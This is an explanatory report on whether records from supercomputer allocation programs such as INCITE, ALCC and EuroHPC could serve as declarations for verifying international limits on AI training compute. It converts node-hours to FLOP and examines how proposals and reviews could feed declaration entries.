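# Using supercomputer allocation programs to declare and check scientific computing

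## What supercomputer allocation programs are and what a verifier needs

Supercomputer allocation programs divide time on publicly funded supercomputers among researchers. Scientists submit proposals, reviewers judge them against one another, and the winners receive a fixed amount of time on a named machine. The best-known American programs are INCITE and ALCC, which award time on the Department of Energy's machines. In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body of the European Union and its partner states, runs several access calls. All of these programs produce proposals, reviews, award lists, usage accounts and project reports.

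That paperwork might also help verify international agreements on AI. Some researchers have drafted agreements that would cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI model. The chips in a modern supercomputer can train such models, so a state that signed would have to convince other states that its scientific machines were doing science. The question is whether allocation records could help show this, even when the government under suspicion owns the machine.

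### How a shared supercomputer works

A supercomputer consists of many servers, called nodes, connected by a network fast enough for thousands of them to work on one problem. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has 9,408 nodes in 74 cabinets, according to a data set from the research group Epoch AI. Each node combines a general-purpose processor with several accelerators, chips that perform very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Accelerators are good at training neural networks as well as simulating plasmas and proteins, which is why people drafting an AI agreement would take an interest in a machine bought for astrophysics.

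Users work remotely. A user prepares a program and submits a job, which is a request for a certain number of nodes for a certain time. Software called a scheduler keeps waiting jobs in queues and starts each one when enough nodes are free. It also records each job's project, user, nodes, and start and end times. Slurm is a common scheduler, and the user documentation of the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) covers its queues and job accounting.

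Allocation programs measure computing time in node-hours. A node-hour is one node reserved for one hour. A job that holds 2,000 nodes for six hours counts as 12,000 node-hours, however efficiently it uses them. Frontier could supply about 82 million node-hours a year if every node ran continuously, though no real machine runs without interruption.

Each job draws on a project's allocation, the node-hours awarded to the project for a fixed period. NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*, from the department's computing center in Berkeley, compares this to a bank account in which usage is a withdrawal. Once the account is empty, users can't charge anything more to it. One scientist, the principal investigator, is responsible for the project. The policy document INCITE (2024) requires that person to approve each user account, divide the hours among teams and send the facility regular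 reports, typically every quarter. So when a node is running users' work, there should be a job record, a project account charged for the work, and a written justification for the project's allocation.

### The programs

The Energy Department's Office of Science started INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) in 2004, reserving 10% of its high-end computing for the wider scientific community, including private industry, whether or not the department funded the research. The program now awards up to 60% of the time on Frontier and on Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It calls for proposals once a year. Panels of outside scientists judge the research, computing specialists judge whether the code is ready for the machine, and access begins in January. For 2026, INCITE (2025) announced 75 projects chosen from 143 proposals, which had requested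 more than 141 million node-hours on three machines. The largest Frontier award among the announcement's highlights, 1,228,800 node-hours, went to a San Diego group that simulates a protein on the surface of HIV. A fusion company, Type One Energy, received 1,100,000 node-hours to study impurities in a planned pilot plant.

ALCC, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, is named after the Department of Energy's office for Advanced Scientific Computing Research. Outside peer reviewers and facility experts assess the proposals, but the department itself makes the selection. DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals Information* assigns that decision to an internal working group of program managers and ASCR leadership. The program favors work close to the department's mission, responses to national emergencies, and researchers new to machines of this size. A presentation by the DOE Office of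 Science (2009) cites an earlier example of emergency work, storm-surge calculations for the Army Corps of Engineers after Hurricane Katrina. ALCC awards run from July to June, and the 2026–27 call offers an estimated 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora, with smaller amounts on two other machines.

Discretionary time is the share that a facility's own management awards, up to a tenth of the total at Oak Ridge and Argonne. Teams can apply year-round, and management judges proposals on strategic impact and feasibility without an outside science panel. Most of these awards are small. A team planning an INCITE proposal can use one to adapt its code and collect performance data. But directors may also award time to support the center's strategic goals, a looser criterion than any in the competitive programs. *Allocation Programs and Awards*, from the Argonne facility (ALCF),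 also lists an early-science program for new machines before full production and a program called APEX for teams applying AI to scientific problems.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking procures supercomputers that national centers host and operate, and it manages between 35% and 50% of their capacity, depending on the class of machine. It sorts applicants mainly by how much computing they need. Benchmark and development calls serve small requests, and the Regular Access call serves large ones. The Extreme Scale call is for extremely large allocations on LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, MareNostrum5 in Spain and Jupiter in Germany (LUMI, *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open*). A committee of scientists and engineers ranks the Regular Access proposals (EuroHPC JU, 2025). Awards last one year, and a final report is due within three months of the project's end. Access is free for open science, meaning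 research whose results the team makes openly available.

European peer review of this kind is older than EuroHPC. In 2010, PRACE, the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe, began running a competitive review for time on the continent's leading machines. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, PRACE ran the review on the Joint Undertaking's behalf when the first EuroHPC machines came into service, and the Joint Undertaking took over at the end of 2022. The procedure has therefore run continuously for about sixteen years, mostly before governments paid serious attention to limiting AI training.

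All of these programs allow AI work, and lately they encourage it. INCITE's 2026 awards include 1,000,000 node-hours on Aurora for a University of Michigan project to build foundation models (large models that users adapt to many tasks) for materials, and another 1,300,000 for foundation models in drug discovery. EuroHPC JU (2025) opened a separate call for AI in science, which extends to large language models. A verifier who learned that a machine had run only reviewed science would therefore still need to know whether it had trained AI models and how large the training runs were.

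### What a verifier has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out the most useful division of the problem. In their scheme the owners and users of large computing clusters declare what they own and what they ran, and an outside verifier checks that the declarations are both correct and complete. They break this into four tasks:

- **Accuracy.** The facility really did the work it declared, whether that was training a model, running an existing one, or something other than AI.
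- **Compliance.** The declared work obeys the rules. An operator could honestly declare a prohibited run and hope that nobody noticed.
- **Full accounting of known machines.** No large undeclared job ran on a declared cluster.
- **No hidden machines.** No undeclared cluster exists that is large enough to matter.

If all four hold, no large violation can have taken place. Baker and colleagues point out one gap in this logic. A cheat could do half of the needed computation on a declared machine and half on a hidden one, staying under the limit on both. They suggest stricter limits for each task to leave a margin. They also note that a rational cheat will go wherever detection is least likely, so the regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part.

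The scheme from Baker and colleagues covers large-scale AI computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end AI chips used over several months. Most of their analysis concerns companies that train and serve models, but much of what the operator of a science machine would declare is not AI. They address that case in a short appendix. They suggest that the operator could move the work to chips that are not specialized for AI, or do the same task with neural networks so that AI verification methods apply. Neither looks practical for a fusion code that a team has spent years adapting to Frontier. They also suggest that the verifier could use a checking protocol for that kind of workload, classify the job as non-AI from its code or its pattern of data movement, or, if the work is not sensitive, use methods that do not preserve confidentiality.

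That last option gets only one line in the appendix, but it matters a great deal for open science. Verifying an AI company is difficult in large part because its declaration would contain model weights and training code that it wants to keep from rivals. Baker and colleagues therefore rely on special hardware and jointly secured computers to prevent leaks. An astrophysics group that intends to publish its results has much less to protect, so an inspector could often just read its proposal and code.

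The third task is full accounting, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The verifier estimates how many chip-hours the cluster delivered, subtracts those that verified work used, and checks whether the remainder is large. Allocation programs already do a version of this calculation for each project. It can't reveal hidden machines, because the records of a known machine contain no evidence about an unknown one.

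### Supercomputers in a draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) is the most detailed treaty text so far, and it covers scientific machines. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Its controls apply to any "covered chip cluster", defined as a set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, and its list of examples ends with "every supercomputer".

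The leading supercomputers are far more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s perform about 15.8 petaflops, or 15.8 million billion operations a second, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Frontier's peak is about 2,000 petaflops, more than 120 times as much, even though that figure is for the slower 64-bit arithmetic that simulations need.

Each government would submit a register of its covered clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type, quantity and interconnections of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. Each declared cluster would then face continuous on-site verification, which could include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and controls built into the chips. The operator could also declare the cluster's workloads, and declared workloads could be rerun to check that the declaration was faithful. These two methods bear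 directly on allocation records. Scher and colleagues leave the details to the agreement's technical body, so the form of a science facility's workload declaration is still undecided.

Under the draft, if the technical body decides that the available methods cannot give enough assurance about a cluster, the cluster's AI hardware must be powered off. An honest laboratory would therefore have a strong interest in being easy to check. The draft also allows verification to vary between clusters, according to how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are for national security. An open-science center could plausibly argue for lighter verification on those grounds, if it could support the claim with evidence.

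### The case for using allocation records

Nobody appears to have proposed using allocation records as this declaration. The nearest idea is in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which describes data centers that keep a registry of their chips' activities, let a verifier check it, and then show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. That registry would be kept for the agreement, and the paper does not consider the records that science facilities already hold. It also warns that showing too few chip-hours remain is hard under most ways of classifying what chips are doing.

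*The NAIRR Pilot*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated how much AI training could be done with the computing time that American public facilities had pledged to a national AI research program. It converted that time into roughly 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train some of the largest foundation models of the day, although no single project could have received all of it. This shows that awarded time can be converted into training capacity, but CSET was not checking whether anyone had cheated, so its calculation supports only part of the case for using allocation records.

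The strongest case for using allocation programs starts with the records they already keep. Baker and colleagues expect that verification by chips and external devices will remain possible to circumvent until substantial research and development is done, but a facility could hand over its proposals, award lists and job records in the first week of an agreement. Every INCITE project also goes through the same steps on the same calendar, so a large account without a reviewed proposal, or a project that stopped reporting, would stand out.

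Scientists write proposals to win computing time, panels write reviews to rank them, and facilities meter usage to stop projects from exceeding their allocations. Records that predate an agreement cannot have been written with its inspectors in mind. Many of the people involved are also outside the government's direct control. INCITE accepts applicants from any country, and typically 10–15% of its panel members are based outside the United States. A government that wanted to pass off a prohibited training run as a peer-reviewed project would need a credible lead scientist, a proposal good enough to persuade that panel, and some research results afterwards. Most of the work is open, so inspection would put far fewer secrets at risk at a science facility than at an AI company.

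A proposal records what a team intended to do and an award records what it had permission to do, but neither shows what the team ran. The job record is more direct evidence, but it lists only the nodes and hours used, not the computations performed, and it is stored on a computer that the operator controls. A block of time diverted to other work could therefore be recorded under a legitimate project's name. How serious that is depends on how large a block that work would need, which a verifier would have to work out for each machine before requesting any documents.

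## How many node-hours a prohibited training run would take

Treaty drafters count FLOP and supercomputer centers count node-hours, so a verifier has to convert one into the other. The conversion is a multiplication:

FLOP per node-hour = accelerators per node × peak FLOP per second × achieved fraction × 3,600

The peak is the manufacturer's figure for one accelerator's maximum arithmetic speed in a given number format. Neural networks can be trained with less precise numbers, so developers mostly use 16-bit arithmetic, where an accelerator's peak is usually several times its 64-bit peak. The achieved fraction is the share of that peak a real run reaches, which is well below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other nodes. The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Dividing a treaty's FLOP limit by the result gives the node-hours a prohibited run would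 need.

### The calculation for Frontier

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer* lists four AMD MI250X accelerators in each node. Each accelerator has two dies. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) gives a 16-bit peak of 191.5 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second for each die, or 383 per accelerator. Papers about Frontier often call a single die a GPU. By that count, a run on "4,096 GPUs" occupied 512 nodes, and a verifier who mistook each GPU for a whole accelerator would overestimate the number of nodes by a factor of two.

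With an achieved fraction of 35%, the formula gives

4 × 383×10¹² × 0.35 × 3,600 ≈ 1.9×10¹⁸ FLOP per node-hour.

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 520,000 node-hours, or 0.6% of the 82 million that Frontier could supply in a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 5.2 million, or 6%. The smaller run would occupy 59 nodes for a year, less than half a cabinet.

The 35% agrees fairly well with measurements. Dash and colleagues reached 38% of peak with a 22-billion-parameter model, 36% with 175 billion parameters and 32% with a trillion. *Democratizing AI* (2025) shows that the fraction falls as a run uses more nodes and they spend more time communicating: 41% on 64 nodes, 36% on 1,024, 32% on 2,048 and 22% on 4,096. These results come from short speed benchmarks. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a completed training run of a language model on 512 Frontier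 nodes, which ran at 52 to 64 teraFLOP per second per die, or 27–33% of peak.

The training estimate in *Democratizing AI* provides a check on the whole formula. From measured speeds, the team projected that training an 80-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take 25.5 days on 1,024 nodes, or about 627,000 node-hours. At the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run would use 9.6×10²³ FLOP, just under the draft treaty's limit. The formula predicts about 500,000 node-hours for a run of that size. Recomputation probably explains part of the gap, because the team repeated some arithmetic to save memory and its percentages seem to include the repeats.

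### Why the achieved fraction should be set high

A verifier who guesses the fraction too low will overestimate how many node-hours a prohibited run needs. If the verifier assumed the 22% that Frontier reached on 4,096 nodes, a prohibited run would seem to need about 820,000 node-hours, and 600,000 unexplained node-hours would seem too few for one. But a team could train on 64 nodes at 41% and finish in about 290 days, using only 440,000 node-hours. A verifier who guesses too high will only have to ask an honest facility about smaller discrepancies.

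*Democratizing AI* also reports that large matrix multiplications on a single die, with no communication, reached at best 125 teraFLOP per second, or 65% of peak. A full training run is unlikely to beat that rate, at which 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 node-hours. So 520,000 node-hours is a reasonable estimate of what a competent run would use on Frontier, but the tolerance, the largest unexplained amount that is still too small for such a run, should be nearer 280,000. This caution is reasonable because the same software reached 62% of peak on the Nvidia chips of Perlmutter, the Berkeley center's machine.

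A fraction of peak measured on one kind of chip can't be used for another. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% of peak for steady training on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. These fractions are lower than Frontier's, but the B300's 16-bit peak is 2,250 teraFLOP per second, so 21% of it is about 470, which is more than the theoretical peak of an MI250X. When a center replaces its machine, the verifier has to redo the calculation.

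The operation count also depends on number format, because Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent of the work or the total operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher. Nvidia's H100 can do roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and developers now train in 8-bit too. The draft's estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week for 10²² FLOP holds only if the chips run at their full 16-bit peak or at half their 8-bit peak. On a machine with fast 8-bit arithmetic, the verifier should therefore base its calculation on the 8-bit peak, which could halve the tolerance.

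### Aurora and LUMI

Aurora has 10,624 nodes with six accelerators each, for a total of 63,744 (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, *Aurora*, 2025). *AERIS* (2025), which describes a weather model trained on the machine, gives each accelerator a 16-bit peak of 458 teraFLOP per second. The model's developers sustained 10.21 exaFLOP (10.21×10¹⁸ operations) per second across 10,080 nodes. They reported this as 38.4% of peak, but it is about 37% if each accelerator's peak is 458 teraFLOP per second. At that speed, Aurora would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 27 hours.

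The same team also trained on LUMI, whose accelerator nodes have the same four MI250X chips as Frontier's, and reached 34.8% of peak on 1,008 of them. The table uses 35% for all three machines.

| Machine | Nodes | Accelerators per node and 16-bit peak of each | FLOP per node-hour | Node-hours for 10²⁴ FLOP | Node-hours for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 9,408 | 4 × 383 teraFLOP/s | 1.9×10¹⁸ | 520,000 (0.6% of a year) | 5.2 million (6%) |
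| Aurora | 10,624 | 6 × 458 teraFLOP/s | 3.5×10¹⁸ | 290,000 (0.3%) | 2.9 million (3%) |
| LUMI | 2,978 | 4 × 383 teraFLOP/s | 1.9×10¹⁸ | 520,000 (2%) | 5.2 million (20%) |

A prohibited run would be hardest to notice in the accounts of the most powerful machine. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a week on the whole of LUMI, but only slightly more than a day on the whole of Aurora, where a single INCITE award can be several times larger than that run.

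### Which limits a public supercomputer could break

Scher and colleagues would limit the training of new models to 10²⁴ FLOP. They set this slightly below the 3×10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave some room for better algorithms. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. The weights of many of these models are already public, so the agreement can't stop people from using them, but it might stop large modifications. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

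The 10²³ limit is probably the one that matters for a supercomputer, because a government that wanted a capable model would have little reason to train one from scratch when it could copy an open model onto the machine and continue training it. On Frontier, continued training would exceed that limit after about 52,000 node-hours, or 28,000 at the cautious assumption of 65% utilization. A verifier who checked only for a 10²⁴ run could miss this violation.

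The European Union's AI Act sets a much higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer but does not prohibit the training.

The largest commercial runs are bigger still. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest run in its published findings, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of these numbers are rough, because Epoch AI estimates a model's training computation from its benchmark scores when developers disclose too little.

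| Training computation (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Frontier node-hours at 35% | Share of Frontier's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft agreement: approval and monitoring | 5,200 | 0.006% |
| 10²³ | Draft agreement: limit for existing models | 52,000 | 0.06% |
| 10²⁴ | Draft agreement: limit for new models | 520,000 | 0.6% |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | 5.2 million | 6% |
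| 10²⁶ | Upper bound for most Claude models of 2026 | 52 million | 63% |
| 10²⁷ | GPT-6 Astra, approximately | 520 million | More than six years |

If governments capped training at 10²⁷ FLOP, they could almost ignore public supercomputers. Even with a cap of 10²⁶, a violator would need most of Frontier or nearly a third of Aurora for a year, and hundreds of research teams would notice that their jobs weren't running. Dash and colleagues' example, a trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP. At the speed they measured, it would take more than four-fifths of Frontier's capacity for a year. In 16-bit arithmetic, Frontier is equivalent to about 14,600 H100s, while Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

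A training run becomes feasible at 10²⁵ FLOP, but it would be easy to notice. At 10²⁴ FLOP and below, a government could fit a run into the machine without anyone noticing the lost capacity, so allocation records would be needed to detect it.

Ordinary science already reaches these thresholds. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, each with 1.3 billion parameters active at a time and each trained on four trillion tokens. By the six-operation rule, each took about 3×10²² FLOP, so both would have needed the inspectors' approval. Training for the finished language model on Frontier ran in 21 segments of up to 12 hours, so it used at most about 2×10²³ FLOP. The *AERIS* team wants to train a more detailed weather model and expects it to need about 1.5 million node-hours on an exascale machine.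 On Aurora, that would probably be between 4×10²⁴ and 5×10²⁴ FLOP, several times the threshold for the proposed ban.

The draft would let its technical body authorize exceptions for activities it judges safe, and it gives medical technology and self-driving vehicles as examples. A weather model seems a good candidate, but the facility would have to declare the run as AI training and get the exception first. A verifier can't assume that a project is under the limit because its purpose is scientific.

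### How the tolerance shrinks

The tolerance is proportional to the threshold, so it would shrink if the threshold were lowered. Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could lower the threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agreement's executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. If the threshold fell tenfold, a facility that had balanced its accounts to within 280,000 node-hours would need to balance them to within 28,000.

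The most likely reason to cut the threshold is better algorithms, which let a developer get the same capability from less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, and the threshold followed, Frontier's 280,000 node-hours would fall to 35,000 after three years. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, argues that Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ is very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computation, because it brings frontier capability closer to the reach of unmonitored clusters. One reply pointed out that the figure covers most of the year's Claude models and that the strongest may have used more.

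Algorithmic progress may erode a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP more slowly than a higher one, because many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). A technique that saves a great deal of compute at 10²⁷ FLOP may save little on a run a thousand times smaller, so progress at the frontier is a poor guide to how fast the threshold should move.

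Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what threshold each kind of enforcement stops working. They expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first, but monitoring of known facilities to keep working, because inspectors and devices watch each chip individually. That reasoning doesn't apply to allocation records, because an account of node-hours has a margin of error. Once the tolerance is smaller than that margin, a balanced account no longer rules out a violation.

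A cheat can also split a training run between supercomputers. Training programs regularly save the model's state to a file, and another machine can resume from that file, so two supercomputers could take turns without a fast link between them. If each were allowed the full tolerance for unexplained node-hours, together they could complete a prohibited run while both stayed within the limit. The limit therefore has to apply to the country's total. The verifier would convert each facility's unexplained node-hours to FLOP, using that machine's own figures, and add them up.

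A prohibited run could also be spread over time. The Frontier language model's 21 segments ran mostly within one month, but nothing technical would have stopped the team from spacing them over three years. Commercial developers have a reason not to do this, because hardware and algorithms improve while a slow run is still going. Epoch AI uses this opportunity cost to model the longest sensible run. An agreement that succeeded in restricting new chips and AI research would weaken that reason, since a government would gain less by waiting for better ones, and a slow run on an old machine would look more attractive. An annual account with a fresh tolerance each January would miss a run spread over several years.

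These reductions multiply. Starting from 280,000 node-hours, a verifier who wanted to exclude a 10²⁴ run spread over three years and two machines like Frontier could leave only about 46,000 node-hours unexplained on each machine per year. That is 0.06% of each machine's annual capacity, or the equivalent of five nodes running continuously. For the 10²³ limit on existing models, the equivalent is half a node running continuously.

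## Turning proposals and awards into a declaration

Because the tolerance is so small, a verifier needs an explanation for nearly every node-hour a machine delivers. Allocation programs could supply much of this information if the operator can turn each project's paperwork into a declaration entry. The entry would list who did the computing, its purpose, the software used, the number of nodes, and whether the work trained an AI model. Applicants already provide all but the last of these in some form.

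### What applicants already write

INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* calls for a one-page summary, a narrative of up to 15 pages, a staffing plan, a milestone table and short biographies. About four pages of the narrative are for the significance of the research, six for its objectives and five for the computing.

| Part of the proposal | What the applicant gives | Use to a verifier |
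|---|---|---|
| Aims | Expected advances, competing work, earlier INCITE awards | The declared purpose |
| Codes | The application for each milestone, libraries, numerical methods | Software to look for on the machine |
| Run plan | Number and size of large runs, use of accelerators, pace of use over the year | A pattern to compare with job records |
| Node-hours | Amount for each machine and milestone, with the calculation | The size of the entry |
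| Scaling evidence | Measured speed of the production code at different node counts | A check on the node-hours requested |
| Data | Storage, transfers in and out, plans for publication | Possible signs of training data or exported models |
| Team | Roles, qualifications, collaborators of the past five years | People an inspector could interview |

The milestone table is already close to a declaration. For each milestone, the applicant lists the machine, node-hours, software, storage, tasks, and start and completion dates. The INCITE (2025) template for the 2026 round adds the number of nodes in production-size runs. An operator could copy most of this into an entry without asking the scientists anything.

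The run plan is more detailed. Applicants describe their large runs and explain how they arrived at the total. In the template's example, a request for 1,000,000 node-hours could be either one run of 10,000 hours on 100 nodes or ten runs of 10 hours on 10,000 nodes. (The first would take almost fourteen months, so the example is only an illustration.) The two plans use the same number of node-hours but would leave very different job records, so the declaration should include the run plan as well as the total.

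Scaling evidence shows how a code's speed changes as it uses more nodes, on a problem of fixed size or one that grows with the number of nodes. Applicants may also report the percentage of peak speed they reach on a single node, and AI teams can submit accelerator utilization or power measurements. For an AI project, a verifier could use these measurements in the FLOP calculation instead of a general assumption such as 35%. A verifier could learn little from a fluid-dynamics code's measurements about how fast the same nodes could train a neural network.

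The data fields would probably catch little, because a large language model and its training text could fit within the storage of an ordinary climate or turbulence project. The 2026 template requires a special justification only when a project needs more than 500 terabytes of working storage, and the 2027 instructions raise that to a petabyte (1,000 terabytes). Ten trillion tokens of text, at roughly four bytes each, take up about 40 terabytes, and the finished weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up less than one terabyte in 16-bit format.

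ALCC applicants answer nearly the same questions as INCITE applicants. The Department of Energy's *2026 ALCC New Project Narrative template* repeats INCITE's wording on planned computations and node use, including the million-node-hour example. The department's *2026 ALCC Milestone Table template* has the same rows for machine, node-hours, run size, storage and software. One declaration format could therefore serve both programs. Applicants to EuroHPC's Regular and Extreme Scale calls also make a scientific case, justify a request for a particular machine and show that their code can use it. The forms differ, so someone would have to match the European fields to the common format once for each call.

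### What the two reviews would catch

For the scientific review, INCITE convenes panels of specialists from universities, national laboratories and industry. At least half the panelists are established figures, such as department heads or fellows of scientific societies. One primary and two secondary reviewers read each proposal, and the panel then meets to rate and rank all its proposals. Reviewers must declare conflicts of interest and stay out of discussions where they have one.

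INCITE (2026) uses a questionnaire to ask its panels whether the problem is important, whether the methods are likely to lead to valid conclusions and how good the team's recent research is. It also asks whether the applicants have justified the computing time, for instance by explaining the resolution their simulation needs. A panel of nuclear physicists would very likely notice an invented project, an unknown principal investigator with no relevant work, or a method that doesn't suit the problem. A short publication record isn't suspicious in itself, because INCITE sets aside 10% of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorates.

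Most of the technical reviewers are staff of the two facilities, and at least one person from each facility reads every proposal. Reviewers use the questionnaire from INCITE (2026) to assess whether the project needs such a large machine, whether the request is realistic and how soon production runs could start. Ratings range from "Ready", for a team that can compute efficiently right away, to "Not Ready or Not Appropriate". This review would catch a cover story based on a code that doesn't run on Frontier or that gains nothing from 2,000 nodes.

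At least five people read each proposal across the two reviews. Applicants also receive copies of two technical reports and three or more panel reports, so anyone with an emailed copy could show that a facility had later altered a review. These readers and copies make it hard to invent a reviewed project after the fact.

But both reviews end in the autumn, before the project runs its first job, so neither group would notice if a real team with a good proposal ran something else in March. Reviewers also have little chance of detecting a moderately padded request for node-hours. On Aurora, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take less than 15% of a 2 million node-hour award, and few reviewers could say with confidence that a novel simulation needs 1.7 million node-hours rather than 2 million.

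Insiders also make the final choice. INCITE's awards committee consists of the program manager, the directors of the two facilities, their directors of science and senior management. The committee uses the panels' rankings but decides how much time each project gets, and it can cut requests to fit in more projects. If it does, the run plan on file will describe more computing than the project received. A declaration should give the award and the original request as separate figures, and attach a revised run plan if they differ.

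ALCC's reviewers examine similar points. The Department of Energy's *2020 ALCC Review Questions* include a question about what the team could accomplish with fewer processor hours. This would help a verifier, because a good answer separates the computing the project needs from the computing the team would like to have. None of these questionnaires covers how much computation will go into training a model, so a proposal to train a very large one could get top marks from every reviewer if it were excellent science on a well-prepared code.

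### How large the awards are

For 2027, INCITE expects to award each project between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours on Frontier or Aurora, and applicants who want more must explicitly justify it. At 35% of peak, 500,000 node-hours on Frontier could supply just under 10²⁴ FLOP for training a model, almost exactly the draft treaty's limit, and 2 million on Aurora could supply about 7×10²⁴. Even the smallest award in the expected range is therefore about the size of a prohibited run, so a verifier can't clear ordinary projects as too small to matter. The 2026 list includes some awards below that range, with several of 400,000 node-hours on Frontier and a few of 100,000 or 200,000 on Aurora, but even these could hold a run that broke the 10²³ limit on further training of existing models.

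INCITE scheduled its 2027 announcement for November 2026, so the figures here are from the 2026 round. In that round INCITE accepted about half of the proposals, and 14 of the 75 awards were on the early-career track. INCITE gives a quarter to a third as the historical success rate for new proposals, and renewals of multi-year projects probably account for part of the difference. Applicants requested 141 million node-hours, while INCITE's share of Frontier and Aurora would be about 105 million if every node ran all year. Polaris, an older and much smaller Argonne machine, adds little.

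In ALCC's 2025 round, the Department of Energy (2025) awarded over 38 million node-hours to 56 projects, 25 of which the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility lists on its two machines. The average award across all 56 projects, about 680,000 node-hours, is a poor measure of training capacity because it combines machines whose nodes differ greatly in speed. A declaration therefore has to keep each machine's node-hours separate.

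INCITE and ALCC together support about 130 projects a year, so an inspectorate with a few technically trained people could read every project's proposal.

### A declaration entry for one project

One of the larger 2026 awards went to Gaute Hagen, a nuclear physicist at Oak Ridge, for calculations of the structure of atomic nuclei and their reactions with neutrinos and electrons. INCITE's fact sheets (2026) list time for the project on three machines. The draft entry below uses only public information. "Held privately" means INCITE or the facility should have the information in a proposal, review or account, and "missing" means the application has no specific field for it.

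| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Ab-initio Nuclear Structure and Nuclear Reactions | Public |
| Program and year | INCITE 2026, new project | Public |
| Principal investigator | Gaute Hagen, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Public |
| Other team members | From the staffing plan | Held privately |
| Purpose | Predict properties and reactions of nuclei, in support of experiments such as DUNE and LEGEND-1000 | Public |
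| Method | Quantum many-body calculations from basic nuclear forces | Public in outline |
| Node-hours awarded | Frontier 1,000,000; Aurora 1,200,000; Polaris 200,000 | Public |
| Node-hours requested | From the proposal | Held privately |
| Node-hours used | From the facilities' accounts | Held privately |
| Codes | From the milestone table | Held privately |
| Run sizes and dates | From the run plan and milestone table | Held privately |
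| Scaling evidence | From the proposal | Held privately |
| Data stored and transferred | From the proposal | Held privately |
| Review reports | Two technical, three or more scientific | Held privately |
| Planned training FLOP | "None", or a figure | Missing |
| Largest model trained | "None", or number of parameters | Missing |
| Starting weights | "None", or model and version | Missing |
| Type of training data | "None", or a description | Missing |
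| Release plan for trained models | "None", or a description | Missing |

The public fields identify the project but don't give enough detail to check it. A physicist could confirm that Hagen exists, that he works on this problem and that such calculations need large computers. But nobody could compare the entry with the job records without the codes and run sizes.

The verifier can add a calculated line to the entry showing that the three awards together, at 35% of peak, could supply about 6.4×10²⁴ FLOP of training, more than six times the draft's limit for new models. (For Polaris, this assumes four Nvidia A100 accelerators per node, each with a 16-bit peak of 312 teraFLOP per second.) If the entry ended with its public fields, the verifier would be taking that much computing on trust, though the figure is no reason to suspect nuclear physics.

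The entry should include each team member's employer. Hagen's employer, for example, also operates Frontier. This would hardly matter in an ordinary audit, but in a check on whether the American government is cheating, a principal investigator at a national laboratory is a less independent witness than one at a foreign university.

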